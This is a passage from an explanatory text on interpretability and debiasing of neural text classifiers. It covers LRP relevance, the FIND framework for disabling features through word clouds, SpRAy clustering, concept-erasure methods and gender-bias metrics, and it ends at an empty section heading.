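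- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the most relevance for the wrong group that the network had chosen. Accuracy again rose most with LRP.

These results are good evidence that LRP finds words that affect this network's predictions and distinguishes words that support a class from words that count against it. The comparison did not include LIME, so the results do not show that LRP is better than LIME. A post with 50 missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change in accuracy may come from the damage to the text.

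### Starting at a feature instead of the output

An explanation that starts at the output combines all the features. In the made-up classifier that labelled Nancy Lee a nurse, the score for "nurse" was 0.8. LRP divides this into 1.2 for the pronoun feature, 0.3 for the patient-care feature and −0.7 for the feature that responds to operations. It then distributes each amount among the words and adds up each word's shares.

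Adding up relevance across features can hide what the features respond to. Suppose "surgery" contributes 0.3 to the value of the operations feature and 0.35 to that of the patient-care feature, and these features have weights of −0.7 and 0.6 for "nurse". "Surgery" then receives −0.21 through the operations feature and +0.21 through the patient-care feature. These add up to zero relevance for the output, even though both features respond to the word.

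Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues avoided this by starting the propagation at the feature. The starting relevance is the feature's own value, such as 1.5 for the pronoun feature. LRP divides this value only among the words that produced it, without using the output weights at this stage.

The backward calculation used to explain why the classifier chose "nurse" for one biography can start at a feature instead of the output. It then shows what that feature responded to in the biography, and repeating it for every training text shows what the feature responds to in general. For the 3,832 training biographies and 30 features in *FIND*, this produces 114,960 separate lists of word relevances. People need a summary to use them, so *FIND* turned them into word clouds.

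### Objections to LRP

Conservation does not by itself determine how much relevance each input should get. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and pointed out that different rules can satisfy them. Their alpha-beta rule, for example, divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately. The two groups get shares *α* and *β* of the total, which must add up to one. The unit with inputs 2 and 1 shows how much depends on this choice:

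| Rule | Relevance of first input (contribution 3) | Relevance of second input (contribution −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −1 |
| *α* = 2, *β* = −1 | 4 | −2 |
| *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *α* = ½, *β* = ½ | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2, but the last row gives positive relevance to an input that lowered the value. Researchers also apply different rules to different layers of the same network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with *ε* = 1 for the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

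The proportional rule has a strong advantage for the text features described above because its relevance scores have a direct meaning. Only one layer of weights lies between the word vectors and the feature, so a word's relevance is the amount it added to the winning n-gram's score, plus its share of the bias. Relevance scores have no such direct meaning in a network with dozens of layers, so researchers have to validate a rule there with tests such as word deletion.

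A heatmap may also depend on only part of the network. A common sanity check is to replace the weights in the later layers with random numbers and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot explain what those layers do.

Rules that pass on only positive contributions (*α* = 1, *β* = 0) are prone to this fault because repeatedly dividing relevance among units averages out differences. Suppose a network has two units in each layer, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely at the left unit is split 50.4% to 49.6% between left and right, and relevance that started entirely at the right unit is split 49.6% to 50.4%, so the explanations of the two units are almost identical.

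This affects the proportional rule less, because the rule keeps negative contributions. A share can then be 150% or −50%, as in the first example, and differences need not shrink from layer to layer. The check also has a weakness, because randomizing the weights in later layers leaves the values in earlier layers unchanged. LRP uses those values too, so even a faithful heatmap may keep some of its old outline. Neither problem is serious for a feature in a one-layer text network, where LRP starts below the output weights and crosses only one layer.

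Even a correct explanation may not help its reader. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), participants saw three pieces of text that an explanation method had selected as evidence, and guessed which class the classifier had predicted. A confident correct answer scored 1 and a confident wrong one −1.

| Evidence shown | Product reviews | Scientific abstracts |
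|---|---|---|
| Single words chosen by LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| N-grams chosen by LRP | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Single words chosen by LIME | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Random n-grams | 0.12 | 0.29 |

On the abstracts, people learned about as much from random n-grams as from the single words that LRP ranked highest. LRP's n-grams did better, mostly when the classifier's prediction was correct. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni concluded that people should see LRP's words in context. They also asked participants to use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers, and none of the nine methods they tested performed impressively. All of these explanations started from the classifier's output, so the scores don't measure how well people understand single features, but the advice about context applies to features too. In a convolutional network, max-pooling selects a whole n-gram for each feature, so the context is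 already included.

### From single texts to lists for a class or a filter

Arras and colleagues also used LRP to describe a classifier's behaviour on a whole dataset. They computed how relevant each word in the 7,532 test posts was to a given discussion group and listed the 30 words with the highest values. They did this for their convolutional network and for a support vector machine that used only word counts. The two were almost equally accurate, at 80.19% and 80.10%.

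The lists revealed a difference between the classifiers that their accuracy did not. For the group about space, the network's list began with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the support vector machine's list included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". These names are spurious cues. The name "henry" occurred 201 times in the training posts, and 79.1% of those occurrences were in the space group.

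The ranking reflected the size of a word's relevance, not the number of posts in which it mattered. "She" came 20th on the support vector machine's list for medicine, largely because it appeared 18 times in one post. The lists also describe classes rather than features, so readers can learn little about any one of the network's 800 features from a clean list for "space". A spurious cue outside the top 30 would not appear.

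Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) summarised the filters of text classifiers in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. They trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative and examined the n-grams that max-pooling selected for each filter.

Many of these n-grams turned out to be noise. Max-pooling picks a winner from every text, even when nothing in it suits the filter. In one favourable product review, many of the filters for the negative class selected phrases although the review contained nothing strongly negative. To separate such accidental winners from the rest, Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold:

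1. Find the class for which the filter has the largest output weight.
2. Run the classifier on many texts. For each text, record the filter's value and whether the classifier predicted that class.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest value above which the prediction matches the filter's class at least 75% of the time.

They then set every value below its threshold to zero. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and the classifier became slightly more accurate. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it could be removed from the network. A summary that shows every winning n-gram will therefore contain many phrases that the classifier does not need. The 75% level was a rule of thumb, and the right level depends on the model and the data.

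Jacovi and colleagues also found that one filter can respond to several unrelated patterns. They split each n-gram's score into the parts contributed by its words, as in the table for "heart surgery". One filter's score of 6.42 for "still working perfect", for example, was the sum of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62. They then grouped the n-grams above the threshold by how their scores were divided among the words.

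In a classifier of business reviews, one filter for the positive class had two groups of n-grams. The larger group, with 83% of the n-grams, contained praise such as "am so grateful". The smaller contained phrases such as "go wrong when". Reviewers mostly wrote "go wrong" as part of "can't go wrong", which explains why it counted as positive. Someone who saw only the smaller group would probably conclude that the network used the filter for the wrong class.

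Filters can also give words negative scores. One filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributed −3.4. Max-pooling rarely selects such phrases, so a summary of the selected phrases does not show them. Jacovi and colleagues found them by searching for low-scoring n-grams that differed from a high-scoring one by a single word.

"Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification" (2018) proposes describing each filter by its class, its threshold, and a list of its patterns, with examples of n-grams that score highly and similar ones that don't. This is a full feature summary, but the paper does not test whether people could use it to judge or correct a classifier.

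### Clustering heatmaps, and the "Clever Hans" classifier

Researchers working on images used a different method to move from explaining single predictions to explaining a classifier's behaviour across a dataset. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy.

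The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps instead highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, a line of text crediting the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

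Lapuschkin and colleagues called such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The name has since spread well beyond images. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, applies it to medical classifiers that respond to hospital identifiers and to language models that pick up on patterns in prompts.

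People had found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which measures how similar the heatmaps are to one another and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
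4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers that the clustering computes from these links. A jump indicates clearly separated groups, and a person then inspects them.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy produced four groups of horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. In the remaining two, it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

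This confirmed a cue that the researchers already knew about. The stronger evidence for SpRAy comes from the neural network, which had seemed sound. The groups revealed that the network partly relied on padding at the edges of the picture to recognise aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. They had checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used this cue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the cue mattered.

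Clustering lets a person check a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps, and it can bring up a cue that nobody suspected. It is much less informative about features, because a heatmap shows where the relevance is, and several features can respond to the same place. One feature might respond to the colour of a horse's coat and another to its texture, but both would highlight the same pixels. A single cue can also be split across groups, as happened with the source tag, which ended up in two because its position depended on the shape of the picture. A cue without a fixed position could be scattered over many groups, especially in text, where the same word can occur anywhere.

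A group of heatmaps therefore doesn't correspond to any part of the classifier that a developer can switch off. SpRAy could show that a classifier relied on the source tag, and the developer could then remove the tags from the pictures and retrain. But the developer would need to know which features respond to the tag to remove its influence from the trained classifier itself.

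## The FIND framework: summarising features and disabling them, 2020

FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling) summarises features instead of grouping heatmaps, so each summary corresponds to one column of the output weights **W**. It requires only the trained classifier, its training data and people to read the summaries, so a developer can use it without first suspecting a particular cue.

### The procedure

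FIND has six steps:

1. Use LRP to compute a relevance vector, with one number per word, for every feature and every training text. The classifiers in FIND read 150 words of each text, so each vector has 150 entries.
2. Draw a word cloud for each feature from the n-grams with high relevance. In a convolutional network, these are the n-grams that max-pooling selected. The font size shows the value that each n-gram gives the feature.
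3. Show the cloud to people and ask which class it suggests. For the biographies, the options were "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either". Ten crowd workers judged each cloud, and the majority answer counted.
4. Compare the answer with the class that the feature supports according to **W**.
5. Disable the feature if the majority did not choose that class.
6. Freeze the feature extractor and refit the output layer on the original training data.

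The comparison in step 4 can reveal that a feature supports the wrong class or is irrelevant to the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a word cloud with phrases such as "love my" and "loves his". If a classifier of reviews uses this feature as evidence for "negative", the feature supports the wrong class. If the classifier sorts products into categories, the feature is irrelevant, because people love all kinds of products. The workers see the cloud but not the weights, so they cannot just agree with the classifier.

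When a classifier has more than two classes, a feature can support several of them to different degrees. For a task with four product categories, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues rescaled each feature's four weights so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, for example, become 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. For each worker, the feature then scored the rescaled weight of the category the worker chose, or 0 if the worker chose "none". The features are ranked by their average score across workers, and a developer can disable those at the bottom.

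The comparison tests only whether people's choice of class matches **W**, so it can miss biases that people share. A worker who knows that most nurses are women might answer "nurse" for a cloud full of "she" and "her", which would match **W** and keep the feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore told the workers not to treat gender words as signs of either occupation. This instruction helps only when the developer already suspects gender bias. Clouds with phrases such as "she supervises nursing students" are harder to judge because they contain both a good reason and a spurious cue. Most workers accepted them.

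The work also grows with the number of features. Ten judgements for each of 30 features make 300, but BERT-base, a widely used language model, has 768 features before its output layer and would need 7,680. For such models, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest instead disabling attention heads, larger components that combine information from different words. They also warn that the word clouds can expose private information because they show phrases from the training texts.

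Another difficulty is that features in some networks can be negative. For a network that reads word by word in both directions (a bidirectional LSTM), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni drew two clouds per feature, one of words that raise its value and one of words that lower it. People are meant to associate the second cloud with the class that the feature counts against. The researchers doubted that these clouds described the features accurately, and their released code supports only convolutional networks.

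### The masking matrix and a worked example

FIND disables features with a masking matrix **Q**, which has the same shape as **W**:

**p** = softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**)**f** + **b**)

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each entry of **W** by the entry of **Q** in the same position. All entries of **Q** start at one, which leaves the classifier unchanged. To disable a feature, the developer sets its column of **Q** to zero. Until someone refits the output layer, setting the column back to one restores the original classifier.

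Here is an invented biography of a female surgeon, in a classifier with three features and **b** set to zero:

| What the feature responds to | Value in **f** | Weight for surgeon | Weight for nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical terms | 1.0 | 1 | −1 |
| Female pronouns | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Nursing terms | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The score for surgeon is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the score for nurse is −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. Softmax turns these into a probability of 27% for surgeon, so the classifier wrongly answers "nurse". Suppose most workers answer "it could be either" for the pronoun cloud. The feature's weights in **W** favour nurse, so FIND disables the feature. The scores become 1 and −1, and the probability of surgeon rises to 88%. A male surgeon with an otherwise identical biography would have received 88% even before the feature was disabled.

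**Q** has a separate entry for each class, so it could also mask a feature for one class only, but FIND does not use this option. In the example, masking only the nurse entry gives scores of −0.5 and −1, and a probability of 62%, because the pronouns still count against surgeon. The option makes more sense with several classes. Phrases such as "my 3 year old son" are a plausible reason to classify a review as toys but are only accidentally associated with clothing, so a developer might mask only the clothing entry.

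Refitting is useful because the original weights were adjusted to work together. If pronouns already identified most of the nurses, training would tend to give nursing terms a smaller weight. Masking the pronoun feature leaves that weight too small, and the starting scores in **b** may also be wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues say refitting is meant to make full use of the remaining features. Refitting cannot bring a disabled feature back, because **Q** stays fixed and multiplies that feature's weights by zero.

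### What disabling a feature guarantees

A disabled feature has no influence on the prediction for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. CAIPI's counterexamples offer a weaker guarantee because they only make a cue less useful during training. FIND's guarantee holds even if the word cloud was misleading, although the developer may then have disabled the wrong feature.

The guarantee applies only to the disabled feature, so the classifier can still use the same cue through other features. Suppose the classifier above has a fourth feature that responds to phrases such as "her patients", with a value of 1.0 for this biography and weights of −0.5 for surgeon and 0.5 for nurse.

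| Version of the classifier | Probability of surgeon |
|---|---|
| All four features active | 12% |
| Pronoun feature disabled | 73% |
| Pronoun feature disabled, fourth feature's weights refitted to −1.2 and 1.2 | 40% |

The refitted weights are invented, but refitting on the same biased data favours a change in this direction. By the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, 89.7% of the women in the two occupations are nurses, compared with 13.3% of the men. Any remaining sign of gender therefore helps the output layer predict the training labels, unless the medical features already determine them. A signal that is right 68.2% of the time, like the traces of gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in their stripped biographies, would indicate "female" for about 65% of the nurses and 37% of the surgeons.

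An additional experiment in FIND indicates how much information features can share. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled 20 of the 30 features in bidirectional LSTMs trained on restaurant reviews. Macro F1 fell from 0.799 to 0.763 at worst, which they interpreted as a sign of redundancy. The same step lowered the score by up to 0.086 on product reviews, and by up to 0.133 in convolutional networks trained on the restaurant reviews, so the overlap varies. Where the overlap is large, the remaining features can probably replace a disabled spurious feature as easily as a useful one.

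### Removing directions instead of single features

If a cue is spread over many features, a developer can remove the combination of features that reveals it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, such as gender, from the features. This classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They then subtract from every feature vector the part that this sum depends on:

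**f**′ = **f** − (**w** · **f** / **w** · **w**) **w**

Here **w** is the list of the gender classifier's weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and features of 2 and 1, the sum is 2. The projection changes the features to 0.8 and −0.6, which makes the sum 0. Disabling only the first feature would leave a sum of 0.8. FIND's mask is the special case in which **w** has a single non-zero entry.

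Another linear classifier can often still predict gender from the projected features, so Ravfogel and colleagues train a new one and project again, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. They then freeze the feature extractor and refit the output layer, as FIND does.

They first tested the method on word vectors. A linear classifier separated words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy before the projections and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate after the projections. They also compared the learned projections with directions chosen by people, which is especially relevant to FIND. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten learned projections, but 80.7% accurate after the researchers removed ten directions based on word pairs such as "she" and "he". People therefore seem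 to overlook many of the ways a network represents gender, although these directions came from word pairs, not feature summaries.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the method on the biographies, with all 28 occupations. With BERT features and 300 rounds of projection, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical difference between the shares of men and women classified correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095. About half of the gap remained, even though the method had removed far more than a few features.

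*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with one projection based on group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the remaining information less. The number of rounds therefore does not mean that gender requires hundreds of separate directions.

All such methods need training examples labelled with the unwanted property, so they cannot find a cue that nobody suspects. The classifier trained to detect the property may also rely on other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that this happened even in conditions designed to favour learning only the intended concept. In the biographies, a gender classifier could rely on words about nursing, and projecting these out would remove real evidence about the occupation.

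### Information that linear removal leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a property from features in one step. It defines features as "linearly guarding" the property when no linear predictor can use them to do better than a constant guess. For gender, this requires the average feature vector to be the same for men and women. Other differences between the groups can remain, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows an example in which a curved boundary still separates them after LEACE.

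This matters less for the surgeon-or-nurse classifier, because its output layer is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that with more classes, even a linear output layer can reveal the property through its predictions. Suppose a classifier has two features, and the people in the dataset form four clusters at the corners of a square. Men are at two opposite corners and women at the other two. Both groups have the same average, and no straight line separates them. But a classifier with four classes can give each corner its own class, and the predicted class then reveals the person's gender.

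Removing these patterns too means losing some useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a property became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured the loss of useful information as the unwanted property was removed. Less was lost in more capable models, whose features separated different properties better. This suggests that disabling features may also work better on such models, though the experiments did not involve masks or word clouds.

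There is also a conflict that no linear method can avoid when the cue and the class are linked in the data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that linear removal cannot hide a property both in the whole dataset and within each class without losing all linear evidence about the class. The biographies illustrate the reason:

- Suppose gender is hidden within each occupation. Male and female nurses then have the same average feature vector, **n**, and male and female surgeons have the same average, **s**.
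- The average for all women is 0.897**n** + 0.103**s**, because 89.7% of them are nurses. The average for all men is 0.133**n** + 0.867**s**.
- The difference between these two averages is 0.764(**n** − **s**). To hide gender in the whole dataset, this must be zero, so **n** must equal **s**. A linear output layer then has nothing to separate nurses from surgeons with.

A developer who wants to correct this classifier should therefore try to hide gender within each occupation. If the features are still linked to gender overall, that is not necessarily a fault, because occupation and gender are strongly associated in these data. Ravfogel and colleagues had already taken a step towards this by training each gender classifier on examples from a single class.

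He and colleagues tested LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using features from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. For every model, the attribute LEACE was meant to remove was still readable within classes. They then changed LEACE to equalise the averages within each class. They tested this version on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube. It recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and revealed about as much about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did.

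### Refitting the output layer on balanced data

A developer can also refit the output layer on data in which the cue no longer helps, instead of removing features. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this method, called last-layer retraining, after finding that networks often learn the useful features but give spurious ones too much weight. They divide the data into groups, such as landbirds over water, and draw the same number of examples from each. They then train a new output layer on these examples and leave the feature extractor unchanged.

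The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one contradicts or follows from the other, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled by whether they are toxic.

| Dataset and spurious cue | Original classifier | Refitted on a balanced part of the training data | Refitted on balanced new data |
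|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% |

The gains were often large, but average accuracy fell. On CivilComments, for example, it dropped from 92.1% to 87.2% with the new data. The training data worked less well than the new data because the feature extractor had already learned from those examples, and its features for them differ from those for new examples of the same kind.

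On the image datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues also used a penalty on large weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 92.9% with this penalty and 87.7% without it. The penalty disables features automatically, and the balanced data determine which ones remain.

FIND also refits only the output layer, but on the original, imbalanced data. Earlier work had reported that refitting helps even on unbalanced data, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the balance of both the training data and the refitting data, from small groups 5% the size of the large ones to groups of equal size. Refitting tended to beat ordinary training only when the refitting data were better balanced. On the four standard datasets, refitting without any balancing either lowered accuracy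 on the worst group or made no clear difference.

If FIND reduces a classifier's reliance on a cue, the mask is more likely to be the cause than the refitting. Refitting on balanced data requires someone to know the cue and label the groups. The two methods could be combined, with FIND's word clouds revealing the cue and the developer then collecting balanced examples for refitting. Refitting would then no longer reward the classifier for using the cue through other features.

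### Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can also make predictions worse. This may be partly because the feature carried some useful information, but Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can drop even when the remaining features fully determine the answer.

They studied linear models that predict a number and have more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assumed that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, in line with theoretical work on how neural networks learn.

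In the simplest case, the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are useful features. The spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂, for a constant *α*. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without *s*, the best fit puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and none on *z*₂, because the training data contain no information about *z*₂. With *s*, the model can also fit the example with a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2.

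The model with *s* therefore predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *αz*₂. It gives *z*₂ a weight of *α* through the spurious feature, while the model without *s* gives it none. For a new example with *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 1, the result depends on *α*:

| *α* | Correct answer | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Removing *s* increases the error whenever *α* is between 0 and 4, because using *s* then gives a better guess about *z*₂ than ignoring it. In larger models, the same feature can help the model guess one missing pattern but mislead it about another. Removing the feature then harms groups in which the first pattern varies and helps groups in which the second varies. Khani and Liang also proved that the model with *s* can be more accurate even with balanced data, where *s* and *y* are unrelated in both the training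 and the test sets.

Their experiments with neural networks showed similar effects. One network predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious cue. Removing the cue lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. The training set had only 1,000 labelled examples. In another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models shrank as the training data grew.

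This explanation applies only partly to FIND. Its biography classifier has 30 features and 3,832 training texts, so the data leave far fewer patterns uncovered when the output layer is refitted. An output layer with BERT's 768 features, trained on 500 texts, would be closer to the case Khani and Liang analysed. A fall in accuracy after FIND could also have a simpler cause, such as a test set in which the disabled cue still predicts the class.

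They also consider classifiers with several spurious features. In an example with two, each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. This can happen even with enough data, because refitting moves weight to the remaining features that carry similar information. Disabling a feature that responds to pronouns can therefore make the classifier rely more on another that responds to "husband".

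Other features can completely replace a removed one, as happens in Khani and Liang's remedy for lost accuracy. They used a model with the spurious feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trained a model without that feature on both these labels and the original ones. In the linear case, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first on unaltered examples, because it reconstructs the spurious feature from the others. The developer therefore has to test the refitted classifier on examples where the cue does not match the class, as well as check that the feature is disabled.

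## The FIND experiments: crowd workers, gender bias and shifted data

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested FIND in three experiments. In the first, they checked whether people can recognise useful features from their word clouds. In the other two, they used FIND to correct classifiers that had a gender bias or did poorly on texts from a new source.

All three experiments used convolutional networks with 30 features, trained on between 100 and 10,144 texts. For each task, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting points, corrected each one separately and averaged the results. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged the word cloud for each feature, so each task took 900 judgements.

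### Ranking features by human judgement

The first experiment used two sets of reviews. The Yelp classifiers labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the Amazon Products classifiers sorted reviews into clothing, music, office products and toys. The researchers trained them on only 500 and 100 reviews respectively, so that some features would detect useful patterns and others would overfit.

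For Yelp, the workers chose one of five answers, from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative". A feature scored 2 if the answer fully agreed with the class that **W** favours, 1 if it partly agreed, 0 if the worker saw no sentiment, and −1 or −2 if the answer pointed to the other class. One feature averaged 2.0 because all ten workers gave the best possible answer. Another averaged −0.7 because some workers read its cloud as positive while the classifier used it as evidence for "negative".

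The researchers sorted each network's features by average score and divided them into rank A (the best ten), rank B and rank C. They then disabled one or two ranks at a time. If people judge features correctly, disabling rank A should lower performance the most and disabling rank C the least. The table shows macro F1 after each change, including results from repeating the experiment with bidirectional LSTMs.

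| Ranks disabled | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon Products | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, Amazon Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

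In the convolutional networks, disabling higher-ranked features hurt performance more on both datasets. Each rank has ten features, so the number of disabled features cannot explain the differences. On Yelp, the workers' scores also did not depend on the size of the weights, so large weights do not explain the differences either. This is good evidence that word clouds let people without training tell which features such a network depends on.

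It is less certain that disabling rank C improved the Yelp classifiers. Macro F1 rose by 0.011, while its standard deviation across the three networks was about 0.04. Judging the gain against that spread is somewhat too strict, because the researchers tested the same networks before and after, but they did not report the change for each network. The gain was larger on other measures. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.2%, and F1 for positive reviews rose from 0.666 to 0.730, while F1 for negative reviews hardly changed. The plain average of the two class F1 scores therefore rose by 0.030.

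On Amazon Products, even the rank C features helped a little, and they helped more when other features were missing. Disabling them alone lowered performance by 0.008, but disabling them in networks that had already lost the rank A features lowered it by a further 0.075. With only the rank C features left, the classifiers still put 53.6% of the reviews in the right one of four categories. A low rank therefore does not prove that a feature is useless, and a developer cannot tell from a ranking how many features to disable.

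### Why the ranks failed for LSTMs

For the LSTMs on Yelp, the ranks did not predict how much the score would drop. Disabling rank B lowered the score by 0.014, while disabling rank A lowered it by only 0.001. On Amazon Products, the three ranks were in the expected order, but ranks A and B differed by just 0.005.

This result is why Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues doubt the accuracy of their LSTM word clouds. The clouds showed only the three words from each training text that raised a feature most and the three that lowered it most. The workers judged the two clouds separately, without seeing the phrases the words came from. An LSTM adjusts its features as it reads, so the effect of "good" can depend on an earlier "not". A convolutional feature depends on one short phrase, which its cloud can show in full.

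Redundancy may also have contributed, since the LSTMs lost little performance on Yelp whichever ten features the researchers disabled. The differences between these choices were about as large as the variation between networks. Even perfect summaries might not have let people predict such small effects. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but either makes it harder to use FIND on networks of this kind.

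### Measuring gender bias with FPED and FNED

For the second experiment, the researchers used two measures of bias from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). Dixon and colleagues had studied a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments in the classifier's training data but in only 0.5% of all comments.

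The false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED) compare the error rates for each group with the overall error rates:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of negative-class texts that the classifier labels positive. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of positive-class texts that it labels negative. The letter *t* stands for a group. In FIND, one group consists of texts with words such as "he" or "husband", and the other of texts with words such as "she" or "mother". "Nurse" is the positive class for the biographies, so a false positive is a surgeon labeled a nurse, and a false negative is a nurse labeled a surgeon.

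Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the male surgeons and 21% of the female ones, and 15% of the surgeons are women. The overall false positive rate is then 4%, and FPED is |0.04 − 0.01| + |0.04 − 0.21| = 0.20. This equals the difference between the two groups' rates, as it always does when the overall rate lies between them. FPED is zero whenever the groups' error rates are equal, even if both are as high as 21%.

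Dixon and colleagues applied these measures to 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates, so any difference in error rates had to come from the terms. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used ordinary test texts, where the groups can differ in other ways. For example, female surgeons may work in different specialties from male surgeons, and part of an FPED could reflect that difference.

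Both measures also depend on the threshold, the score above which a classifier chooses the positive class. If a classifier chooses that class less often and its false positive rates for two groups fall from 30% and 10% to 15% and 5%, FPED halves even though the first group's rate is still three times the second's. The results of FIND are therefore easiest to interpret where FPED and FNED change in the same direction. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced measures that don't require a threshold.

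### Results for surgeons and nurses

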